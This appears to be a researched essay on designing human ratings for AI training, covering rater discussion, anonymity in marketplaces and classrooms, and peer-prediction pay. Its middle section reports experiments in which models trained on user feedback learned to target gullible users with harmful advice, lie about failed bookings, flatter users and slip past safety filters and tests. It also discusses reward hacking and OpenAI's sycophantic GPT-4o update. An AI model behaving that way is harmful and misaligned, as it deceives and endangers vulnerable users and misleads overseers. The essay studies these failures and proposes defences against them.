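When three raters are each right 70% of the time, majority voting gives 78% accuracy. A lone dissenter is 2.3 times as likely to be mistaken as correct, so discussion improves accuracy only if correct dissenters persuade the majority more than 2.3 times as often as mistaken ones do. If correct dissenters win 60% of their arguments and mistaken ones win 10%, accuracy rises to 85%. If both win 30%, perhaps because they are equally confident and nobody can check the facts, accuracy falls to 71%.

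A rater can cite a reference book to support a drug dose but has no comparable evidence that an answer's tone is cold. Schaekermann and colleagues used two tasks that differ in a similar way. Workers judged whether a text stated a particular relation, which had an objectively correct answer, and looked for sarcasm, which is more subjective. Whether a group could settle a case depended on how much its members disagreed at the start and why, and on how much and how well they argued.

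The workers could attribute a disagreement to a vague definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an overlooked detail, a lack of expertise or personal taste. Discussion should help most with overlooked details, because one worker can show the others what they missed. It can't supply context that nobody in the group has. A group can agree on what a vague term means, but the next group may choose a different meaning, so the organiser has to define it for everyone. If workers disagree because their tastes differ, reaching agreement may only mean that someone gave in.

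*Judgment Sieve* (2023) adds context where an item is ambiguous and uses discussion where people disagree. The researchers recruited workers to discuss example cases in hour-long sessions, used the discussions to write guidelines, and gave the guidelines to annotators who had not taken part. Annotators can therefore learn from others' reasons without seeing their votes on the same items. The discussions cost $20 per participant, compared with $3 to $5 for a set of ten annotations. One set of guidelines can serve any number of annotators, but a mistake in it would affect all of them.

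In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data annotation and argue that developers often treat disagreement as noise when it reflects real differences in people's experience and values. They also warn that workers in insecure jobs may give the answers they think the client wants because they fear losing pay. Hiding these workers from one another would not solve this, because each can still guess what the client wants. Hiding raters from one another is also not enough if they all see the same AI-generated suggestion. According to the review, workers tend to confirm a plausible suggestion because disagreeing takes more effort, so the suggestion can influence them much as seeing another rater's vote would.

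### Rating alone, then talking

A common compromise is to have people rate alone, then discuss and revise. UAI, ICML, and Schaekermann and colleagues all used versions of it. If the organiser keeps both sets of ratings, the independent judgments are still available after the discussion.

Agreement within a group doesn't show that discussion helped, so a more informative test is to have separate groups discuss the same items and compare their conclusions. Stelmakh and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair, but not between different pairs. Rastogi and colleagues summarise three experiments on grant review in which separate panels agreed with each other less after discussion than individual reviewers had before it.

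Averaging alone should have made the panels agree more. If any two individual scores have correlation $r$, the averages of two separate groups of $k$ people have correlation

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If two individuals' scores have a correlation of $r = 0.3$, the average scores of two five-person groups would have a correlation of 0.68. Panels that agree less than individuals have therefore lost information that averaging their members' first scores would have kept. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that each panel's own biases may have shifted its scores in a different direction. The panel members knew one another's identities, so anonymous panels might have done better.

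People who rate alone first can still be influenced afterward. Teplitskiy and colleagues' reviewers all recorded a score before they saw the invented ones, and they still changed it almost half the time. Some reviewers may have the opposite problem and stay too close to their original score. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues mention frequent complaints that reviewers change their scores too little after reading authors' replies, and say the evidence is mixed on whether this kind of revision is useful.

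How much a person changes their rating after seeing others' ratings can also be informative. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using each person's resistance to others' opinions to improve group estimates. This is plausible if people who know the answer are harder to sway. But in the grant experiment, men and highly cited reviewers kept their scores more often, although men's initial scores were no closer than women's to the average of the other reviewers' scores, and citation record made little difference to that closeness. Closeness to the average is a crude measure of quality, but giving stubborn raters extra weight might reward status or confidence more than knowledge.

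For AI training, the independent ratings are better when the developer wants to know what people prefer or how divided they are. The revised ratings may be better for factual questions, as long as raters can show one another evidence and have no incentive to agree for its own sake, such as pay for matching answers. Counting a rater's independent and revised ratings as separate votes would be a mistake, because both come from the same person.

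A developer could test whether discussion is worth its cost on a small sample. Raters in two separate groups of three would judge the same pairs of answers alone, then discuss them within their group and vote again in private. If the two groups' verdicts match more often after discussion than their majority votes did before, discussion has probably helped raters notice real differences between the answers, although both groups could still have been persuaded of the same mistake. Including a few questions with known answers would help detect such mistakes. If the verdicts match no more often than before, the money would be better spent on more independent ratings.

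## Does hiding raters from the people they rate make them more honest?

Some people who rate others under their own names inflate their ratings or don't report bad experiences, because a bad rating may provoke retaliation and a good one may earn a favour. Organisers make raters anonymous to remove these pressures. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from online marketplaces, where buyers and sellers rate each other, and from classrooms, where students mark each other's work.

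### How fear of retaliation distorted eBay's ratings

Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay auction could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (*Engineering Trust*, 2012) studied about 700,000 sales from this period while advising eBay on a new system. About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have rated each other in 49% of sales, but they did so in 64%.

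The correlation between the buyer's and seller's ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Some correlation is expected in either order, because a bad sale can leave both sides unhappy, but the gap suggests that many sellers were responding to the buyer's rating rather than to the sale. When both sides left a negative, neutral or later withdrawn rating, the seller had rated second more than 85% of the time. When only the buyer complained, the buyer had usually waited until the seller had given a positive rating and could no longer retaliate.

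Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales that both sides rated, but retaliation can be rare even when many buyers fear it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 buyers are unhappy and 180 of them keep quiet to avoid a bad rating. If sellers retaliate against half of the other 20, only 1% of sales involve retaliation, yet 90% of the complaints are missing. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of eBay sales, but in a sample of American sales, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. Some unhappy buyers no doubt had other reasons for not complaining.

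Other marketplaces already hid each side's rating until both had rated or a deadline had passed. On MercadoLivre in Brazil, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn, but Brazilian buyers may also have had worse deliveries or different habits. RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to hidden ratings in 2005. After that, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating did not change significantly.

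### Hiding the rating or hiding the name

An organiser can delay showing a rating until the other side has rated too, or can permanently hide who gave it. Delay prevents either side from choosing its rating in response to the other's, but it doesn't protect a rater who will meet the rated person again.

| Arrangement | What the rated person sees | How retaliation remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| eBay's open ratings | Each rating and who gave it, immediately | A bad rating in return |
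| Airbnb's simultaneous reveal | Each review and who wrote it, after both have reviewed or two weeks have passed | Action outside the review, or in a later dealing |
| eBay's detailed ratings | Only averages, after at least ten ratings | Guessing the rater from a change in the average |

Bolton and colleagues compared versions of these designs in a laboratory market with 192 students, who took turns as buyers and sellers. The seller chose the quality of the goods after the sale. Buyers paid automatically, so sellers had no legitimate reason to rate them badly. In the open version, either side could wait and respond to the other's rating, while in the blind version both rated at the same time. A third version kept the open ratings but let buyers add a detailed rating that the seller could not respond to.

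When goods had the same quality and price, buyers who left a rating were about 8 percentage points more likely to leave a neutral or negative one in either alternative than in the open version. Ratings also predicted quality better in the two alternatives. A seller with a score of 10 had about an 80% chance of delivering high quality in those versions, compared with about 50% in the open version.

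Fewer traders left ratings in the blind version, where they could no longer earn a good rating by giving one first. The share of buyers who left ratings fell from 80% to 68%, and the share of sellers from 60% to 34%. Adding the detailed rating caused no significant drop. It also raised traders' total gains by 27% (p = 0.027), while the 16% increase in the blind version could easily be chance (p = 0.32).

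eBay chose the detailed ratings. Buyers could score four aspects of a sale from 1 to 5, and sellers saw only averages. Among buyers whose detailed scores averaged 1, about 15% still gave the seller a positive open rating, and at an average of 2, about 30% did. Some of them were probably hiding a complaint behind public praise. It seems to have worked. When buyers with an average of 1 complained openly, sellers gave them a negative rating in return 46.8% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the open rating was positive.

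### What changed at Airbnb

*Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on Airbnb in May and June 2014 that delayed the release of reviews without hiding who wrote them. In the control group, guests and hosts could read the other side's review before writing their own. In the treatment group, Airbnb hid both reviews until both sides had written theirs or two weeks had passed.

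The effect on ratings was small. The share of guests' reviews with five stars fell from 74% to 73%, and the share with negative text rose from 13% to 14%. In *Tit for Tat?*, Holtz and Fradkin (2020) found that the average guest rating fell by only 0.25%, but that guests gave 31% fewer one-star ratings, apparently because they could no longer punish a host for a bad review. The delay therefore discouraged vindictive ratings as well as undeserved praise.

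Guests wrote about 2% more reviews and hosts about 10% more, whereas reviewing had declined in the laboratory. Fradkin and colleagues attribute the increase to curiosity about the hidden review and a wish to have one's own review published. The extra reviewers don't seem to explain the lower ratings. Mantica reports in *How harnessing curiosity can improve online reviews* that the more negative reviews came from people who would have written a review under either system.

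Lower ratings are not necessarily more accurate, though. The researchers found no effect on which hosts got bookings, perhaps because the ratings had changed so little. In another experiment, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon to half of the guests who had gone many days without writing a review. The offer raised the review rate by 70% and lowered the share of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. Yet *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* reports that guests and hosts were then less well matched, probably because the extra reviews were less closely related to quality. An organiser who introduces anonymity should therefore check the ratings against a separate measure of quality.

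Raters may also be generous out of sympathy, which anonymity does not remove. On Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, 80.7% of ratings were between 4.75 and 5 stars by 2014. Holtz and Fradkin explain that clients feel bad about giving a low rating because it can hurt a freelancer's chances of getting work. Private feedback, which does less damage to those chances, did not show the same inflation. Hiding only the client's name would not reduce the harm a low rating does to the freelancer.

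### Anonymous marking in classrooms

Students who assess classmates may hesitate to mark down a friend, and the research on whether anonymity helps is mixed. In *Effects of anonymity on online peer review in second-language writing* (2019), anonymous students gave more feedback on higher-order concerns, as opposed to details, and earned higher grades for their writing. *Investigating anonymity in formative and summative peer assessment*, by Fraile, Monguillot and colleagues, found no significant effect on how fair students thought the assessment was or how much peer pressure they felt. The 177 students came from two class groups, one anonymous and one not, and worked in pairs. About 74% preferred anonymity anyway, including more than half of those who had assessed under their own names. The study did not measure whether anonymous marks were more accurate.

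There is also some evidence against anonymity. *Peer assessment in the digital age*, by Li, Xiong and colleagues, combined earlier studies that compared students' marks with teachers' marks. According to Fraile and colleagues, it found that the two agreed more closely when the students were not anonymous. Fraile and colleagues also cite studies in which anonymous students gave lower marks, but harshness alone can't explain the weaker agreement, because lowering every mark by the same amount wouldn't change the correlation with the teacher's marks.

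Anonymous students may have marked less carefully. But the courses that used anonymity may have differed in other ways, such as how well they trained students to assess. Teachers' marks are also an imperfect measure of quality. A 2019 review that Fraile and colleagues cite stresses that students should be accountable for how accurately they mark.

### Known to the organiser only

The argument for identifying raters is that people take more care when someone can question their judgment, and that anonymity protects careless and malicious raters as well as honest ones. eBay's first rating system, in 1996, let any member comment on any other. The company learned early that it had to control who could rate, and by 2000 it accepted ratings only from the two parties to a sale. eBay users also told Bolton and colleagues about buyers who blackmailed sellers by threatening bad ratings.

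Letting people identify their raters is a poor way to make raters careful, because people usually want high ratings whether or not they are accurate. The organiser has more reason to want accuracy. An organiser who knows who the raters are can check their work, remove those who don't read what they rate, and investigate complaints without revealing anyone's name to the person rated. With eBay's detailed ratings, for example, eBay knew which buyer had given each score, but the seller did not.

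Publishing only an average may not be enough to hide a rater. If a person's first $n$ ratings have an average of $\bar{x}_n$, anyone who sees the average before and after the next rating can work out what it was:

$$x_{n+1} = (n+1)\,\bar{x}_{n+1} - n\,\bar{x}_n$$

If ten ratings average 4.8 and an eleventh lowers the average to 4.45, the new rating must have been a 1. If only one person dealt with the worker that day, the worker can easily guess who gave it. Waiting for ten ratings before publishing the first average does not protect the eleventh rater. Updating the average only after every ten new ratings would protect raters better, because the worker would learn the total of the ten but not the individual scores. Bolton and colleagues found no sign that eBay's sellers identified buyers in this way. Identifying raters would be easier in a small team than on a busy marketplace.

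### When people are rated in AI training

The marketplace results apply most directly when data workers check one another's labels. Workers who take turns checking each other have much the same reasons for leniency as eBay's traders had, and any poor labels they let through end up in the training data. Delaying the results until both have finished would probably help less than it did on Airbnb, because colleagues deal with each other repeatedly. Hiding the checker's name would help more, but checkers might still be lenient if they knew someone could lose their job over a low score.

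These inferences come from marketplaces, and the size of the effect could be very different in data work. A data worker may have more to lose from a bad score than an eBay buyer, which would make retaliation a stronger threat. But an employer can require a verdict on every item, so an unhappy checker can't stay silent as many eBay buyers seem to have done. Planting labels with known errors would show whether checkers catch more of them when their names are hidden.

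When paid workers judge a company's model, the company may be both the organiser and the rated party, so any raters known to the organiser are known to the company they are rating. An outside vendor could keep the names and pass on the ratings under codes, but it might put pressure on raters itself because it wants the company's next contract. Munir and colleagues' concern about insecure workers who give the answers they think the client wants therefore still applies. It would help if pay and dismissal depended on gold questions and other checks of effort rather than on how often a rater favoured the company's model. A model in training cannot resent a low score, but it might learn to tell raters apart and adapt its answers to them.

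General leniency matters less when raters choose between two answers. A rater who adds a star to everything inflates the average, but a rater comparing two answers still has to pick one. Fear of the company or a wish to please it can still affect the result if the company's model is competing with a rival's, or if raters know that the company hopes its new version will beat the old one. In those cases source blinding also protects against pressure from the company, because raters can't tell which answer the company wants to win.

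Members of the public who compare chatbots on a website have little to fear from the companies that make the chatbots. A company could still try to buy their votes with free access or another reward. This is harder if voters cannot prove how they voted.

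## Can a model learn to recognise its raters, and does hiding them help?

A model can learn to treat raters differently without intending to. Training makes an answer more likely in situations like those where it received high ratings. The situation includes everything the model reads before it answers, such as the question, the earlier conversation and any stored notes about the user. If people whose notes describe them as trusting rate a harmful answer highly, and everyone else rates it poorly, training makes the model more likely to give that answer to trusting people and less likely to give it to others.

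The risk is greatest when the rater is also the user, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, because the conversation then contains information about the rater. Paid raters, by contrast, often judge answers to someone else's question.

### When targeting pays

Suppose 2% of raters score a harmful answer +1, the other 98% score it −1, and everyone scores an ordinary answer 0. A model that can't tell the raters apart loses an average of 0.96 points per conversation by giving the harmful answer. If it can tell them apart, it can give the harmful answer only to the 2% and gain an average of 0.02 points, with no penalty from the other raters.

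Most cues are less reliable than that. Let $p$ be the share of raters who are susceptible, $s$ the share of them who show some cue, and $f$ the share of everyone else who shows it. Giving the harmful answer whenever the cue appears earns an average of $ps - (1-p)f$, which is a gain only if

$$\frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

When 2% of raters are susceptible, targeting them is worthwhile only if the cue is more than 49 times as common among them as among the other raters. When half are susceptible, the cue only has to be more common among them. Imperfectly hiding raters from a model can therefore work if susceptible raters are rare and the remaining clues are weak. In the 2% case, a trait that 5% of the other raters share can't make targeting worthwhile by itself, even if every susceptible rater has it. A combination of traits might, and so might a training method that gives extra weight to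 susceptible raters' praise.

### The experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this kind of targeting in practice, though with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model from Meta. Another copy of the same model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10, except in one setting, where GPT-4o-mini did so.

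The researchers trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad, not from comparisons between answers. In each round, the model held a batch of conversations, and the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. KTO made replies like the highest-rated ones more likely and replies like the lowest-rated ones less likely, and the updated model then started the next round. This selection can magnify a small group's influence. If the ranking covers all the conversations together and a susceptible 2% of raters give the highest ratings, they supply about a third of the positive examples.

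The researchers built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a high rating:

- In "therapy-talk", users describe a problem such as gambling or drug use and like replies that encourage it.
- In "booking-assistance", a booking tool fails where the user can't see it, and users dislike hearing about the error.
- In "action-advice", users wonder whether to try something harmful, and those who try it have a good experience and give higher ratings afterwards.
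- In "political-questions", users reveal their opinions and like agreement.

When every simulated user rated this way, harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The model encouraged theft and drug use, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

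The researchers then made only some of the therapy-talk users susceptible. The chatbot received background notes on each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The notes listed traits implying that susceptible users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority.

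A model trained with 10% susceptible users told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small dose to get through his shifts. When the researchers changed only his listed character traits, it encouraged him to stay clean and find other ways to cope. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

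Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. The first mixed existing data on helpful and safe answers into the training data. This did little in therapy-talk, even when the added data made up 75% of the total, but it improved scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was best in every setting. In therapy-talk, the model learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter and went on to give clearly harmful replies. In booking-assistance, the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

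Ordinary safety tests may also miss targeting. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxicity, probably because those tests don't contain the cue.

The experiment is strong evidence that ratings can teach a model to target people, but it gives no estimate of how often this happens. The notes made it nearly explicit who was susceptible, so the cue easily passed the threshold of 49. The researchers also wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harm.

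### From simulated users to ChatGPT

User ratings can contribute to flattery in real products too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

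The episode supports the general warning about user ratings, but not the finding about a susceptible minority. OpenAI described flattery across the product and did not report that the model had singled out particular users. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2% experiment with real users.

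### Do cues about the user make models more flattering?

Later studies have measured how finished models respond to information about the user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts in which the community thought the poster had behaved badly. They counted a reply as flattering if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no background, with a student's real conversations, or with a short profile drawn from them.

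| Model | Flattering replies, no background | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the information. Some of the effect of conversations also has nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations raised flattery by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

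A larger test, with fictional users, separated the possible causes more carefully. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each tailored to a particular user and designed to draw unwarranted agreement. They counted only failures to challenge claims that needed correcting. Adding that user's profile raised the rate of such failures by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding someone else's profile made little difference, so the content of the profile seems to matter as well as its presence.

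*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates, with a median of 97% across 18 models. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of stored memories and neutral questions that made models flatter the user, so that figure doesn't show how often memories lead to flattery in ordinary use.

A model can also flatter a user whose profile is empty. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users merely stated an opinion, and that users' claimed expertise made little difference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, with no profile, models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time when the message signalled that the user didn't want to be contradicted, compared with 14% when the user seemed open to disagreement. The grader considered the user's openness when judging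 replies, so part of that gap may come from the scoring.

These results show which information a model could use if doing so earned it higher ratings, but none of them shows that user ratings taught the models to respond to the cues.

### Removing the profile

The simplest way to hide a user from a model is to delete the user's stored profile. Williams and colleagues tested this in part, using a version of therapy-talk in which half of the users were susceptible. When they removed the profile but left fairly clear hints in the user's message, the model learned harmful behaviour even faster than it had with the profile. When the hints were subtle, the model distinguished users poorly from one message but easily from two.

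In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. If it behaved this way when only 2% of users were susceptible, it would lose an average of 0.18 points per conversation under the scoring in the earlier example. Its average score would be positive only if more than about 21% of users were susceptible. Training with fewer susceptible users would presumably make the model either more selective or less harmful, but the experiment doesn't show which.

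Deleting only the sensitive parts of a profile may not be enough. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use this cue faster than it learned to use notes that described people as gullible. In real data, a field this harmless would rarely separate the groups so well. Rare details are the most dangerous, because a cue has to be uncommon among other users to pass the threshold.

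Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much conversations reveal about users to finished models. Inappropriate agreement was 3.5 points higher when models had both a profile and a long conversation from the same fictional user than when they had neither. With the conversation alone, it was about 1.7 points higher, so removing the profile eliminated only about half of the increase. Real conversations can also be revealing. In Jain and colleagues' survey, 71% of students said GPT 4.1 Mini had described their political views at least somewhat accurately from their chats, and 45% said so of Claude Sonnet 4.

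The developer should also remove the profile before the model writes the answers that people will rate. If a model has already learned to give harmful answers only to the 2% who like them, every harmful answer in its records will have a good rating, because nobody else received one. Training on those records with the profiles deleted may teach the model that everyone likes harmful answers.

Without a profile, an assistant can't suggest vegetarian recipes unless the user mentions being vegetarian again. *PersistBench* includes 100 questions where a stored memory is useful, to catch models that avoid flattery by ignoring memories. Performance on these questions was only weakly related to performance on the others, which suggests that an assistant can remember a user's diet without flattering them. A developer could keep common, practical details and delete opinions and personality traits, but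 it's uncertain how much usefulness this would preserve.

### Asking someone else to rate

If a randomly chosen person rates each conversation, information about the user no longer reveals who the rater is. The model can still tell that a user is gullible, but the rating will usually come from someone who disapproves of exploiting gullibility. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that a model generally has no information about paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. The exception is when paid raters chat with the model and then judge its replies, as in Anthropic's 2022 project. Having one rater hold the conversation and another judge it would remove that exception.

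Assigning raters at random is important. If doctors rate all the medical answers and lawyers all the legal ones, the topic reveals the rater's profession, and the model may learn each profession's weaknesses. Some matching is worth keeping, since a lawyer may not notice a dangerous drug dose. Choosing at random from a large pool of doctors would at least prevent the model from learning to please a particular one.

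An outside rater who thinks like the user may also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies to their own questions. In Anthropic's data, paid workers choose as if they were the user. In both, when one reply was more agreeable, raters preferred it about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, which aims to capture diverse values by using raters from five countries, the figure was 52%.

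The contrast was sharper when a user made an unfounded moral claim or a mistaken claim about a relationship. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, raters preferred the less agreeable reply 2 points more often. However, the collections also differ in their questions, answers and instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on them. The comparison fits the idea that outside raters reward flattery less, but it can't establish it.

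An outside rater can recognise bad medical advice, but may not know whether a joke suited the user or an explanation was at the right level. Paying someone to read each conversation also costs far more than collecting thumbs-up clicks and exposes private conversations to a stranger. Developers could reserve outside raters for answers about facts, health and risky decisions, and let users rate tone and style.

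### Scoring without seeing the user

A developer can also give the language model the profile but withhold it from the reward model used in training. Under the scoring in the earlier example, this reward model would give the harmful answer the average score of −0.96 whoever the user is. The language model may still identify susceptible users, but targeting them no longer increases its reward.

This works only if the reward model has learned from harmful answers to all kinds of users. The reward model also has to read the question to judge the answer, and the question may contain the same hints as the profile. If susceptible users write in a recognisable way, a reward model trained on their own ratings can learn to score harmful answers highly when it sees that style. Training it on ratings from randomly assigned people would prevent this more reliably than deleting the profile alone.

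Personalisation also suffers, because the reward model can't score a vegetarian recipe higher for one user than for another. The language model might still use the profile sensibly because of its other training, but this stage would not reward it for doing so. Adding the user's diet to the reward model's input would restore that incentive at little risk, since a preference shared by many people is a poor cue for recognising a rater.

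A scorer that rewards agreement with everyone can encourage flattery without any information about individual users, so hiding the user doesn't correct it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values because they were likely to encourage inappropriate agreement. For each value, they trained one version of a small Llama model to favour it and another to favour its opposite, using an AI judge that followed written marking criteria. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the models trained to favour the values and 36.9% in those trained to favour the opposites.

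### Teaching a model to ignore the cue

If developers can't hide a cue, they can try to train the model to ignore it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same way whether or not a prompt contained an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. This made the model less sycophantic. The training also leaves the cue available for questions where it is relevant, but someone has to decide which questions those are.

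Consistency alone doesn't make an answer good, because a model that flatters everyone is consistent. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), methods that reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, consistently increased flattery. The paper suggests that flattery survives this kind of training because models flatter in similar ways each time, whereas reward hacking varies more. A developer using this approach therefore needs to check that the model's answer without the cue is good.

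### An experiment on hiding raters during training

No one seems to have published an experiment that hides raters from a model during training when only a small minority are susceptible, and measures whether the model still targets that minority. Williams and colleagues' version with half of the users susceptible comes closest, but targeting is much easier to reward there.

Such an experiment could start with simulated users and then move to real people and a mild fault, such as praising a weak essay. Researchers would first identify people who rate empty praise above honest criticism, without giving the result to the model, and make them 2% of the users. They would then train copies of the same model in four ways:

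1. The model sees each user's profile, and the user rates the answer.
2. The researchers remove the profile before the model answers, and the user rates the answer.
3. The model sees the profile, and a randomly chosen person rates the answer.
4. The model sees the profile, and a reward model that has never seen any profiles scores the answer.

Each arm would need several training runs, because results can vary between runs. The main measure would be how much more often the model gives empty praise to susceptible users than to others. A random sample of 500 test conversations would include only about ten with susceptible users, so the researchers should test equal numbers of conversations with susceptible users and with others. They should also test pairs of conversations that are identical except for the cue. When testing the second group of models, they should restore the profiles, since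 a product might add them after training.

The researchers would also need questions where knowing the user helps, such as requests for an explanation at the right level. If targeting persists in the second arm, the conversation alone reveals enough to support it. If targeting disappears in the third arm but the explanations get worse, the researchers will have measured how much that protection reduces their quality.

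## Can payment for agreement keep raters honest if they can talk?

Hiding names and votes does not by itself give raters a reason to read carefully. Under a flat fee, a rater who clicks at random earns as much as one who studies both answers, and gold questions help only where somebody already knows the right choice. Peer prediction is meant to reward honesty without known answers by comparing raters' reports with one another. Researchers developed it mainly for product reviews, student grading and crowd work. Most of the evidence for it is mathematical, so how well it works for AI training depends on whether paid raters behave as the theorems assume.

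### Paying for a match

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) explains the idea with a customer, Alice, who hires a plumber, Bob. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that Bob is good, so she expects a 75% chance of good work. Afterwards she reports "positive" or "negative", and the organiser compares her report with another customer's. She earns $1.54 if both are positive, $2.62 if both are negative, and nothing if they differ.

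Alice's own experience changes what she expects the other customer to report. If he is honest, her expected pay is as follows.

| Alice's experience | Chance that the other customer was satisfied | Pay for "positive" | Pay for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 87% | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | 39% | $0.60 | $1.60 |

Either way, she earns $1 more by being honest than by lying. If everyone is honest, nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

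The rarer report has to pay more because equal payments can discourage honesty. Suppose Alice was 95% sure that Bob was good before he did bad work for her. She would still think there was a 67% chance that the other customer was satisfied, so equal payments would lead her to hide her complaint. An AI rater who spots an error that most colleagues will miss has a similar reason to keep quiet.

Honest customers earn about $1.41 on average in the original example. If they all report "negative" whatever they saw, each earns $2.62, and if they all report "positive", each earns $1.54. Both plans are also Nash equilibria. Jurca and Faltings show that whenever the organiser compares a yes-or-no report with only one other, at least one of these two plans pays more than honest reporting. Raters who share a chat group could agree on such a plan with one message, though strangers might never settle on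 one.

### Comparing notes before reporting

Alice's pay keeps her honest only while she is unsure what the other customer will report. Once he tells her that he will report "negative", she earns $2.62 for reporting the same and nothing for reporting the opposite, whatever Bob's work was like.

Jurca and Faltings prove that changing the payments cannot solve this. Suppose the other customers honestly tell Alice what they will report. For honesty to be strictly best, "positive" must pay her more than "negative" if she saw good work, and less if she saw bad work. But the organiser sees only the reports, and the other customers' reports are the same in both cases, so the payment for each answer is the same whatever Alice saw. "Positive" would therefore have to pay both more and less than "negative", which is impossible.

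The proof covers every payment rule based only on the raters' reports. Once raters know one another's reports, no such rule can always pay them more for honesty than for lying. Raters who talk may still be honest, since a flat fee, for example, pays them the same either way.

Comparing Alice's rating with that of a stranger she has never spoken to only partly solves the problem. Suppose Bob did bad work for her but good work for a friend, who tells her about it. She now thinks there is a 70% chance the stranger was satisfied. At the original payments, "positive" would earn her $1.08 on average and "negative" $0.78, so she would earn more by hiding her complaint after a single conversation.

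Peer prediction therefore depends on peer blinding. Raters would have to submit their ratings before seeing or discussing anyone else's. If a developer also wants them to discuss difficult answers, it could base the bonus on the private ratings and pay a flat fee for ratings revised after discussion.

### Agreeing on a plan in advance

Raters who talk only before they see the items don't know what the others will observe, so honesty can still be a Nash equilibrium. But they can also agree to ignore what they see. Jurca and Faltings prove that if raters can give one another different roles, no payment rule makes honesty the only equilibrium.

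Any rule that rewards honesty must pay more for "positive" than for "negative" when a certain number of other raters report "positive". Suppose one more than that number of raters promise to report "positive", and the rest report "negative". None of the raters who promised gains by switching, because each has exactly that number of others reporting "positive". If a rater reporting "negative" would gain by joining them, that rater joins. This repeats until either everyone reports "positive" or there is a mixture of fixed reports that nobody wants to change.

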